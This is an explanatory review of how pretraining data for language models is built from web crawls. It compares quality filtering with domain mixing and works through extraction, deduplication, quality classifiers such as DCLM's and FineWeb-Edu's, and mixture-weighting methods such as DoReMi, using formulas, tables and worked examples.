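# Filtering versus mixing in building web-scale pretraining data for language models

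## What do filtering and mixing each do to a training set?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers split text into tokens, short units such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. They feed the network long sequences of tokens and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, needs no human labels, and large runs now use trillions of tokens.

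Most pretraining text comes from the web, and most open projects get it from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages that goes back to 2008. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes in late 2023, with 3 to 5 billion pages added every month. A lot of it is error messages, navigation menus, stock tickers and copies of other pages. For *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a benchmark for training data, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text of ten years of Common Crawl and got 200 billion documents containing 240 trillion tokens. That is far more than most developers can afford to train on, so they have to choose which part to use.

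Filtering starts from a fixed collection of candidate documents, called the pool, and keeps only some of them. Mixing combines documents from several sources, such as a web crawl, a Wikipedia dump and a code archive, in proportions that the developer sets.

### Budgets, costs and scores

Training cost limits how much text a model can see. The usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the token budget, the number of tokens the model trains on, repeats included. The 6 comes from roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. Li and colleagues use this formula to size the tiers of their benchmark. At the bottom, a model with 412 million parameters trains on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes about 26 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. At the top,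 a 6.9-billion-parameter model trains on 276 billion tokens and takes about 7,300 chip-hours.

The formula does not depend on the content of the text, so a token of spam takes as much compute to train on as a token from a chemistry textbook. This is why the choice of data matters so much and why it can be studied cleanly. A comparison at fixed compute holds model size, token budget and training recipe constant and changes only the documents. The formula leaves out the compute needed to prepare the data, such as scoring every page in a pool or training small trial models to find good proportions. In their review of the field, *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) concluded that evidence at comparable end-to-end cost remains limited.

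Researchers judge the resulting model partly by its cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token in held-out text. A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, or 2 bits per token. Because models split text into tokens differently, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, prefer to report bits per byte of raw text. Their corpus has about 0.293 tokens per byte, so 2 bits per token is about 0.59 bits per byte.

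Loss measures prediction in general, while benchmarks measure particular abilities. The most common benchmark in this literature is MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-way multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. Its drawback for data research is that small models score close to chance. Li and colleagues found that all their models with about a billion parameters scored near 25% under their scoring method, so they also report a CORE score, an average over 22 tasks that give a steady signal even from small models. They rescale each task so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a four-way test, an accuracy of 62.5% becomes (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, or 50 when multiplied by 100.

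### The two operations

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing document x when one samples the pool at random. A filter gives each document a score s(x) and keeps the documents that reach a threshold τ. The training distribution becomes

q(x) = p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ τ] / r

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and r is the retention rate, the share of the pool that passes. Dividing by r makes the probabilities sum to one again, so if a tenth of the pool passes, each document that passes becomes ten times as common in the training stream as it was in the pool. The score can be as crude as a word count, as in one widely copied rule that keeps documents of between 50 and 100,000 words. It can also come from a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by their similarity to a chosen set of good examples.

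Mixing starts from several domains, where a domain is any group into which one sorts documents, by source, topic or format. Write p_k(x) for the distribution of documents inside domain k. The training distribution is

m(x) = Σ α_k p_k(x), with every α_k ≥ 0 and Σ α_k = 1

The mixture is the list of domain weights α_k. In the procedure Albalak and colleagues describe, a sampler draws a domain with probability α_k, then draws a document uniformly from that domain. Each document in domain k therefore has probability α_k / |D_k| of being drawn, where |D_k| is the number of documents in the domain.

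Small domains with large weights run out during training and are repeated. If domain k has n_k tokens and weight α_k, and the training budget is D tokens, the model reads the domain α_k × D / n_k times, where each full pass is an epoch. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, point out that weights proportional to domain size minimize the largest number of repeats, which is one reason proportional sampling is still a default.

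The early open corpora were mixtures of this kind. Gao and colleagues built The Pile, 825 GiB of text, from 22 sources, and filtered Common Crawl made up only 18% of it by weight. They gave more weight to sources they judged better, so one pass over The Pile includes three passes over English Wikipedia, though Wikipedia still supplies only 1.5% of the bytes. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes RedPajama-V1 as an open reproduction of the data behind the first LLaMA models. It has 1.2 trillion tokens in seven parts. Common Crawl supplies 878 billion of those tokens and C4, an older filtered web set, another 175 billion, so about 87% of the corpus was already web text. The second version dropped the other sources. It has over 100 trillion tokens of mostly raw web text, released with 46 quality measures so that users can filter it themselves.

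### One set of weights, two restrictions

Filtering and mixing both assign weights to documents. Xu and colleagues define the general problem as giving each of n candidate documents a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one, so as to produce the best model within the token budget. Nobody can solve this directly, because properly testing one set of weights means training a model on it. Filtering and mixing narrow the search in different ways. Filtering gives each document either zero weight or the same weight as every other document it keeps, while mixing allows any weights as long as all documents in a domain have the same one.

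Suppose a training set contains two web pages followed by two textbook chapters. A filter that keeps one page and one chapter gives the documents weights of (½, 0, ½, 0). No mixture of web pages and textbooks can produce these weights, because mixing gives documents in the same domain equal weight. A mixture with 70% textbooks produces (0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35), which no filter can produce, because filtering gives every document it keeps equal weight. Both methods can produce (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which leaves the data unchanged, and (0, 0, ½, ½), which removes all the web pages. Xu and colleagues prove that whenever there are at least two domains and one of them holds at least two documents, each method can produce weights that the other cannot.

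Since q(x) multiplies p(x), a document with zero probability in the pool has zero probability after any filter. A classifier trained on textbooks can find textbook-like pages in a crawl only if the crawl contains some. Outside information can still influence which documents a filter keeps. DCLM sensibly allows this in its filtering track, where entrants may use scoring models trained on outside data but may not add outside documents or have a model "paraphrase" pool pages into text it has memorised. Its mixing track allows any freely available source except the test data.

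Mixing, by contrast, samples uniformly within each domain, so raising Wikipedia's weight also raises the weight of its worst pages. In *SampleMix*, Xi, Kong and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama-V1. They had GPT-4o grade 420,000 documents from 0 to 10, trained a small model on the grades and ran it over the whole set. A substantial portion of Wikipedia scored low, and the samples they read included very short entries, parsing errors and incomplete text. Common Crawl and C4, both drawn from the web, averaged 5.65 and 4.20. The exact scores are a rough guide, because the small model matched GPT-4o's grade only 56% of the time (83% within one point). GPT-4o's grades also may not reflect what helps a model learn, though Wikipedia stubs are easy to verify by eye.

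Xi and colleagues also found that source labels are poor indicators of content. When they clustered the same documents by similarity, 77% of the clusters containing arXiv papers also contained Wikipedia articles. Weighting the two sources separately therefore cannot control how much text on any one subject the model trains on.

Filtering also changes the proportions of a training set, though no one sets them directly. If half of a pool's science pages pass a threshold but only a tenth of its shopping pages do, the ratio of science to shopping pages becomes five times as large. The resulting proportions are the filter's implicit mixture.

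### What happens as domains get finer

How much filtering and mixing differ depends on how coarse the domains are. Splitting "web" into science pages and shopping pages lets a mixture favour one over the other. Splitting again by format lets it favour tutorials over product listings within a topic. Xu and colleagues show that when each document is its own domain, mixing can produce every possible list of weights, including every list that a filter can produce. If any domain has two or more documents, there are some lists that mixing cannot produce.

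Mixing also does not require outside sources. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a single cleaned crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations to reweight. Dividing the crawl by website would give too many proportions to tune by trial. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and another 14.7 million with fewer. In *R&B*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a middle course, regrouping training data by meaning into finer domains before balancing them.

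Dividing a training set into finer domains makes the mixture harder to tune, even when the number of domains is modest. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) found that its overall findings held up when it went from 7 categories to 15, but it warns that the space of possible mixtures grows rapidly. Many categories also end up with tiny shares, whose contributions are hard to estimate reliably. The paper gives these problems as the reason practical recipes avoid very fine partitions. A filter avoids them because it applies one scoring rule to every document instead of estimating proportions. The rule is easy to reuse on the next billion pages, but it has to be right about what makes a document useful.

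Xi and colleagues tried to combine filtering and mixing by giving every document its own weight. Their method scores each document for quality and for diversity (roughly, how much it differs from its neighbours). It then combines the two scores, with 80% of the weight on diversity in their main run, and converts the result into an expected number of copies. A document with an expected count of 2.3 goes in twice and has a 30% chance of going in a third time. A document with an expected count of 0.1 is usually left out. The document weights determine the domain proportions, so these are not set in advance.

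They trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, drawn from a source set of about 500 billion. The model trained on their selection averaged 47.8% over eight tasks, compared with 46.4% for the best of five methods that optimise domain weights and 46.1% for the set's natural proportions. The gain is real but small, and it comes from one dataset. Their main comparison also leaves out a plain filter that keeps the top-scoring documents. That omission matters because the source set had five times as much text as the training budget, so the average document received 0.2 copies and the method worked largely as a filter with some randomness added in this run.

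### A worked example

This example compares how many distinct useful tokens a model sees under filtering and under mixing when the training budget is fixed. Suppose a developer can train on 100 billion (100B) tokens. The web pool holds 1,000B tokens, of which 20% are useful for the developer's purpose. A separate textbook source holds 10B tokens, of which 90% are useful.

Random web text alone gives 20B useful tokens. If the developer instead gives the textbooks a third of the budget, close to the 33% that Li and colleagues gave to curated sources in their mixing tests, the remaining 67B web tokens contribute 13.4B useful ones. The textbooks contain only 10B tokens, so the model reads them 3.3 times to fill the other 33B. They contribute 9B distinct useful tokens however often the model reads them, which brings the total to 22.4B.

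Next, suppose a filter replaces random sampling, and 60% of the tokens it keeps are useful. It keeps 100B of the 1,000B tokens, a retention rate of 10%, so the training set has 60B useful tokens. The filter is far from perfect, since it misses 140B of the 200B useful tokens in the pool. Finally, suppose textbooks take a third of the budget and filtered web text takes the rest. The web text contributes 67B × 0.6 = 40.2B useful tokens and the textbooks contribute 9B, for a total of 49.2B.

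| Training set (100B tokens) | Useful web tokens | Distinct useful textbook tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web | 20B | 0 | 20B |
| 67% random web, 33% textbooks | 13.4B | 9B | 22.4B |
| Filtered web | 60B | 0 | 60B |
| 67% filtered web, 33% textbooks | 40.2B | 9B | 49.2B |

Mixing in the same textbooks in the same proportion helps a poor web set but hurts a good one, because the textbooks displace web text. At a 33% share, they add 9B useful tokens and displace 33B web tokens, so they increase the total number of useful tokens only if less than 9/33, or about 27%, of the web text is useful.

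But adding textbooks hurts only when their share is too large. One pass through them takes 10% of the budget, and a mixture of 90% filtered web and 10% textbooks gives 54B + 9B = 63B, more than the filter alone. In the one-third mixture, the remaining 23B textbook slots are repeats. Adding textbooks beats the filtered web alone at any share below 15%, and the random web alone at any share below 45%.

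This calculation rests on two assumptions, both false to some degree. One is that a second reading is worth nothing. Albalak and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Niklas Muennighoff and others that repeating data can help about as much as adding new data, up to a limit. If repeats counted in full, the filtered web with a third of textbooks would reach 69.9B and beat the filter alone. The mixture comes out ahead once a repeated useful token is worth more than about 52% of a fresh one. The ranking of the table's last two rows therefore depends on the value of a repeated token, which nobody knows exactly and which presumably falls with each further reading.

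The calculation also assumes that all useful tokens are interchangeable. Suppose the textbooks cover a subject that the crawl lacks. The filtered set then holds 60B useful tokens but none on that subject, and a better classifier or stricter threshold can't change that. The mixture that is one-third textbooks holds 9B useful tokens on it. A model trained on the mixture should do much better on questions about the subject, but it has a third less web text to learn everything else from. If the subject accounts for 2% of the questions on a broad test, raising accuracy on it from 25% to 75% lifts the overall score by only one point, and a filter's advantage on the other 98% could easily hide that.

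## How does a quality filter choose documents, and what does it miss?

A filter for web text is a series of programs. Those that need the least compute run first, so that the more demanding ones have less text to process, and the classifier that scores each page's quality runs near the end. The early steps get less attention than the classifier, although some affect the final model just as much.

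### From web page to candidate document

A crawler saves a page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, and the pipeline has to separate the article from the menus and notices around it. Common Crawl supplies a text version that keeps most of the clutter. Li and colleagues give the example of a 1990 *New York Times* list of flea markets, where a browser warning, a search box and login links come before the first market. The open-source extraction programs resiliparse and trafilatura remove most of this, and the documents they produce are on average less than half as long.

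Li and colleagues applied the same filtering rules to the text from each extractor and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on it. The CORE score was 24.1 with resiliparse, 24.5 with trafilatura and 20.7 with Common Crawl's own text. Switching from Common Crawl's text to resiliparse raised the score more than their best quality classifier did at the same scale. They chose resiliparse because it runs about eight times as fast as trafilatura.

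The next step, language detection, uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a page is in English. A common rule keeps the page if the estimate is at least 0.65. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) uses this cut-off for FineWeb, a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens, as does *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. This step can remove most of a crawl. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens.

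Hand-written rules, or heuristics, then remove pages whose form suggests junk. Typical rules reject pages that are very short or very long, contain too few letters and digits, or contain a lot of repeated text. *Olmo 3* started from 252.6 billion documents. Its length rules removed 103 billion and its symbol rules another 56 billion. After all the rules and the English filter, 38.7 billion remained, about 15%.

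Developers traditionally wrote such rules by looking at samples and guessing thresholds. Penedo and colleagues instead computed over 50 statistics, such as average line length, on a better and a worse version of the same old crawl and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. This gave 16 candidate rules, which they tested by training models on 28 billion tokens each. They kept three, which drop pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, where at least 10% of the characters sit in repeated lines, or where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

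Rules like these take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they measure only form, and code and formulas often break them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that a standard set would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its web science, code and maths data. Rejecting a whole page also discards its good paragraphs, so the pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) cuts only the bad lines, unless the cuts exceed 5% of the page. Rules about punctuation also can't detect an incoherent argument in tidy prose, so *CuraWeb* (2026) adds a model that scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety separately and drops any page that falls short on one of them. This reduced its corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

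### Removing copies

Web crawls contain many copies of the same text because sites mirror each other and Common Crawl revisits pages. A score computed from one page alone can't be used to tell whether that page is a copy, since that depends on what else is in the pool.

Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them word by word. It takes every run of five words in a document, turns each run into an arbitrary-looking number with a hash function, and stores only the smallest number. If two documents share a fraction J of their combined runs, their smallest numbers match with probability J. Penedo and colleagues repeat this with 112 hash functions, sort the results into 14 groups of 8, and treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group. The probability of that is

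P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

Two documents that share half their runs have a 5% chance of counting as duplicates. The chance rises to 77% if they share three quarters of their runs, and to over 99.9% if they share nine tenths.

Penedo and colleagues found that deduplicating each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots separately worked better than deduplicating them all together, and it left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion. They had first tried deduplicating across all the snapshots, which they expected to work best. They started with the newest and worked backwards, which removed up to 90% of the oldest ones, but a model trained on the result did little better than one trained on the text with all its duplicates. To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text that had been removed from it, after deduplicating that text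 on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. Presumably good pages tend to stay online and turn up again in later crawls, so the text that survived from 2013 contained more ads and keyword lists.

Li and colleagues found that deduplication raised CORE from 24.7 to 26.8 at the smaller scale. Yet a single MinHash pass over their finished dataset would still have removed 85% of its documents. The remaining duplicates did not seem to lower its benchmark scores, but much of its 3.8 trillion tokens must be repeated text.

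### Training a classifier

A quality classifier then chooses among the pages that are left. DCLM's is a fastText model, a very simple kind of text classifier. It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and each pair of adjacent words, averages the vectors over the page, and turns the average into a score:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v(x) + b)))

Here v(x) is the average vector of page x, and w and b are numbers fitted in training. The score depends only on which words and word pairs a page contains, and how often, so shuffling the page's sentences would hardly change it.

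Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples. OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers for training chat assistants, supplied 100,000 positives. The rest came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example joins a question to its top-voted answer, and they kept only threads with at least three comments and a best answer scoring 5 or more. The negatives were random web pages that had already passed the heuristic rules and contained little spam, so the classifier learned to separate clear answers from ordinary web text.

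The score is the estimated probability that a document belongs with the positives. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues trained a filter on a language model's grades instead of a collection of good examples. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a prompt that stressed school-level knowledge so that abstracts of technical papers would not dominate. Grading the full dataset with a model that large would take far too much compute, so they trained a small model on 410,000 of the grades and tested it on the other 50,000. Keeping pages with a rounded score of at least 3 reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Even with the small model, scoring took 6,000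 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, not much less than the 7,300 that DCLM's largest training tier uses.

A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on these tests and on others such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the sensible ending to an everyday scene.

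### Comparing the filters

At DCLM's 1B scale (1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens), Li and colleagues applied each of seven further filters to text that had passed the heuristic rules, and compared the results with those from the rules alone.

| Filter | What it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank, top 20% | Pages on well-linked sites | 26.1 |
| Semantic deduplication | Fewer pages from each group with similar content | 27.1 |
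| Classifier on text embeddings | Pages whose overall meaning is close to that of good examples | 27.2 |
| Heuristic rules only | Everything that passes the rules | 27.5 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a 7-billion-parameter chat model rates as suitable for pretraining | 28.6 |
| Perplexity filtering | Pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers predicts easily | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages whose words are often among that small model's likeliest guesses | 29.2 |
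| fastText | Pages similar to instruction data and ELI5 answers | 30.2 |

The word-pair classifier beat a chat model with billions of parameters, which is striking given how much less compute it needs. Three of the filters did worse than having no extra filter. But the small gaps in this table are weak evidence. In other experiments from the same work, models of this size trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 31.1 and 31.7, so a difference of about a point can come from setup details or chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not explore run-to-run variation properly. Their PageRank results are similarly odd, since all five fifths of the pool, from the best-linked to the worst-linked, scored below a random sample of the whole.

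The choice of positive examples made a much larger difference. At the 7B scale (6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens), Li and colleagues varied both the examples and the share of documents kept.

| Positive examples | Share kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | All | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
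| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

All three conventional choices gave lower CORE scores than the heuristic rules alone. A developer who had tested only Wikipedia as the example of good text could reasonably have concluded that quality classifiers don't work. With a higher learning rate, the better classifier's advantage grew, with CORE rising from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3.

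The strictest threshold that Li and colleagues tried worked best, so the best threshold for this classifier may be stricter still. The best threshold may also depend on the training budget, since the unfiltered pool eventually beat every filtered version in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*.

Even the ranking of finished datasets depends on how the tests are scored. Li and colleagues' model reached 50.8% on MMLU when trained on 276 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and 37.3% when trained on FineWeb-Edu. Those scores compare the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters. Under another evaluation program, which compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, the two models scored about the same.

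### What people think is good

Li and colleagues tested whether the best filter is the one that agrees most with human readers. They asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model, with three judgements per document. The annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time on average. Li and colleagues then measured how often each filter ranked a document that people called good above one they called bad, which a random ranking would do half the time.

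AskLLM agreed with people most often, about 82% of the time. But its training set gave a CORE score of about 28.5, against more than 31 for several fastText classifiers. The best and worst fastText classifiers both agreed with people about 73% of the time, so agreement did not distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. On individual benchmarks, the relationship between agreement and score was weak, and it was positive for one question-answering test and negative for another. Li and colleagues suspect that people pick too narrow a range of documents. The sample was small and had already passed the heuristic rules and deduplication, so the study doesn't test whether people can recognise spam. It does suggest that, among pages that are already clean, expert judgments of quality are a poor guide to what helps a model.

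Classifiers also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, changing only the presentation and not the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At the usual threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on which of three classifiers scored them. Some of these gains may be legitimate, since a rewrite can remove clutter and make a text easier to follow.

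Part of the problem seems to be the grades that such classifiers learn from. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students grade 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, the students' scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

### Why better benchmark scores need not mean lower loss

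Stricter quality filtering can improve a model's benchmark accuracy while raising its loss on the good examples used to train the filter. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, where they trained models with 350 million parameters on ever smaller top-scoring shares of RedPajama-V2, using several sets of good examples in turn. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally rose as the filter became stricter. For nearly every set, loss on the good examples fell at first and then rose again, and with two of the sets the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter at all. The usual explanation is that a quality classifier finds web pages similar to the good examples, and that the model improves because its training data is closer to them. If that were right, the loss should have fallen as accuracy rose.

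The reason is in how a classifier ranks documents. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, an ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_pool(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_good(x) / p_pool(x)

p_good(x) is the probability of document x among the good examples, and p_pool(x) is its probability in the pool. A document scores high if it is much more probable among the good examples than in the pool, even if it is rare in both.

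Suppose encyclopaedia-style pages make up 40% of the good examples and 20% of the pool, while question-and-answer pages make up 10% of the good examples and 1% of the pool. The ratio r is 2 for the encyclopaedia pages and 10 for the question-and-answer pages, so their scores are 0.67 and 0.91. A filter that keeps 1% of the pool then takes only question-and-answer pages. The model trains on no encyclopaedia pages, and its loss on the good examples goes up because 40% of them are encyclopaedia pages.

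Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they split one set of good examples into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, loss on the top group fell steadily and loss on the bottom group rose sharply. The top group was also closest to the benchmark questions. They then tried sampling web pages to match the good examples as a whole. This gave a lower loss on those examples than the classifier did but a worse benchmark score, except when the good examples were the benchmark itself.

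They also report that filtered web text can beat the high-quality data it was selected to resemble, with 53.8% accuracy against 50.1%. However, real curated sets are too small to train on, so the "high-quality data" in this comparison was the top 20% of the web pool according to an earlier classifier. The experiment shows that a second, much stricter round of filtering helped, but it doesn't test whether filtered web pages can beat a large library of textbooks.

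When the positive examples came from OpenOrca, a set of chat-style answers, the classifier wrongly associated shortness with quality, because those answers were shorter than the web pages it compared them with.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy score tends to become a worse guide the harder one selects on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) applied this idea to web filtering. Gao trained a classifier to tell OpenWebText2 from raw Common Crawl and used it to build training sets, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents. Each set was 40 GB, so stricter filtering did not mean less text. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell.

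Gao's explanation is that strict selection favours pages that superficially resemble the good examples over pages that are good. This explanation is incomplete. If the score equals true usefulness plus random error, both normally distributed with equal variance, pages two standard deviations above average on the score are on average only about 1.4 standard deviations above average in usefulness. But a stricter threshold still raises the average usefulness of the remaining pages. Performance would fall only if the filter removed something the average does not capture, such as whole kinds of text.

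Gao's other experiment found this. The share of book-like pages in the filtered data stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Pages similar to medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Accuracy on a test built from novels fell after the drop in book-like pages, and accuracy on a medical question test fell after the drop in medical pages.

Gao's work is old and used small models, but Li and colleagues later also found that strict filtering hurt when OpenWebText2 supplied the positive examples. Keeping the top 10% scored 34.7, against 38.3 without a classifier. They got their best results by discarding 90% with a better classifier. How strict a filter can be without hurting results therefore depends on how closely its score tracks usefulness, and on whether its errors fall on particular kinds of text. Classifiers do favour some topics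 over others, which may account for part of their gains as well as their losses.

### Useful pages below the cut-off

If a single score misses some kinds of useful text, some of the rejected pages should be good. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) looked for such pages in a private web corpus at Amazon. Three quality classifiers together sorted the corpus into 200 buckets, and conventional training mixes draw mainly on the top one. The researchers labelled pages in the lower buckets for separate properties, including timeliness, which is how long a page's information stays valid. Breaking news scores lowest on timeliness, and mathematics and how-to guides score highest.

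They tested each property by training small models on the pages that had it, then tried 12 combinations of the best ones. The winning combination kept pages that were above general-audience level, involved at least intermediate reasoning and would not go out of date. It retained 10.3% of buckets 191–199, just below the top. Compared with models trained on the top bucket, models trained on this selection had 10.9% lower loss on answers to a set of maths problems and 13.7% lower loss on two coding tests, but about 4% higher loss on MMLU. Models trained on pages selected the same way from buckets 150–190, which standard pipelines often throw away, also did better than the top-bucket models on coding, but not on maths.

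The finding that much useful text falls below the usual cut-off is convincing. The stronger claim, that rejected data can surpass the best data, rests on an uneven comparison because only the lower buckets got an extra filter. Varshney and colleagues show that keeping only timeless pages improves the top bucket too. They also measured loss on the answers, which is more sensitive than accuracy at small scale but further from what users notice.

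Code may be the clearest example of useful text that a general quality score misses. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) concludes that DCLM's classifier probably favours reading-comprehension material over code. In its tests, filtered web text plus code pages selected for variety gave the best overall results.

### Is the benchmark the right target?

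The natural defence of quality classifiers is that they are meant to raise benchmark scores. Li and colleagues chose their classifier because it gave the highest CORE score, and Penedo and colleagues chose their threshold by comparing benchmark results. On this view, it is not a flaw that loss on a reference set goes up, or that graduate students would have picked other pages. Nait Saada and colleagues similarly hold that such a classifier should be seen only as a way of aligning training data with the tests that follow.

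This is a fair reply to much of the criticism. A model doesn't need to predict navigation menus well, and many developers would gladly accept that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu has higher loss on general web text and social media than one trained on plain FineWeb. The gains also don't seem to come from leaked test questions. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag and trained again, the MMLU score went from 51.8 to 52.7 and the HellaSwag score from 77.9 to 78.4.

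But this defence depends on which tests are used. Nait Saada and colleagues got their best ARC-Easy accuracy by using ARC-Easy questions as the good examples, but that is a doubtful way to define quality. A classifier built from chat answers and simple explanations will likewise do well on a suite made up largely of question answering and common sense. CORE could not have revealed the weakness in code and maths that Li and colleagues report in models trained on DCLM-Baseline. To make their largest model useful for those tasks too, they added a code dataset and a maths dataset to the filtered web text.

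## How are mixture proportions chosen, and how reliable are they?

Developers who add a code or maths dataset to filtered web text have to decide what share of the training tokens it should get. Testing one set of shares properly takes a full training run, so they either follow a rule of thumb or experiment on small models and hope the results carry over to the large one.

### Setting proportions by hand

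In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues describe the common rules. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same weight, while proportional sampling weights each domain by its share of the available tokens, often called the natural distribution. Temperature sampling covers the range between the two by raising each domain's natural share to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. If two domains hold 90% and 10% of the tokens, a temperature of 1 keeps those shares, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%, and a very high temperature gives about half each. Several multilingual models use temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33 to give small languages a larger share. Another rule, UniMax, samples domains as evenly as possible without repeating any of them more than a set number of times.

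Developers also raise the weight of sources they think are good, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3 and Gao and colleagues did for The Pile. These rules need no extra training runs, so they remain the usual starting point and the baseline for more elaborate methods.

### Learning weights during a proxy run

One way to replace judgement with measurement is to adjust the weights while a small proxy model trains. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, did this with two models of 280 million parameters. The first, the reference model, trains normally on default proportions. The proxy model then starts with equal weights on all domains. At each step the procedure measures the proxy's excess loss λ_i on each domain i, which is how far its loss exceeds the reference model's, and updates the weights:

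new α_i ∝ α_i × exp(λ_i)

The sign ∝ means that the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. Suppose two domains each have a weight of 0.5 and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1. After one step, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The large model trains on the final mixture, which is the average of the weights over the whole run.

Subtracting the reference loss matters because a high loss can mean only that a text is unpredictable. Both models have a high loss on a list of random serial numbers, so its excess loss is near zero and its weight falls. Text gets more weight when the reference model has learned it and the proxy has not. Xie and colleagues also tried setting the weights by the proxy's loss alone and by the reference's loss alone, and neither worked as well.

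On The Pile, the method raised the share of Common Crawl text from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the baseline on average over five tasks, and it reached the baseline's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its loss was lower on all 22 domains, including those whose share had been cut. Finding the weights took 8% of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model.

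The result is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the size of the proxy model. When Xie and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter proxy, much closer in size to the target model, the method favoured a different web source (OpenWebText) and the large model improved less. Its average loss over the domains fell from 1.64 to 1.54, whereas it fell to 1.40 with the small proxy. They suspect that their weight-updating procedure works worse on larger proxies.

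The baseline is also odd because it gives Wikipedia 9.2% of the tokens and Common Crawl 11.2%, although they made up about 1.5% and 18% of The Pile by size. Xie and colleagues note that token-based weights depend on the tokenizer, but that is unlikely to explain the sixfold difference for Wikipedia, so part of the gain may come from comparison with a weak baseline.

### Fitting a predictor to many small runs

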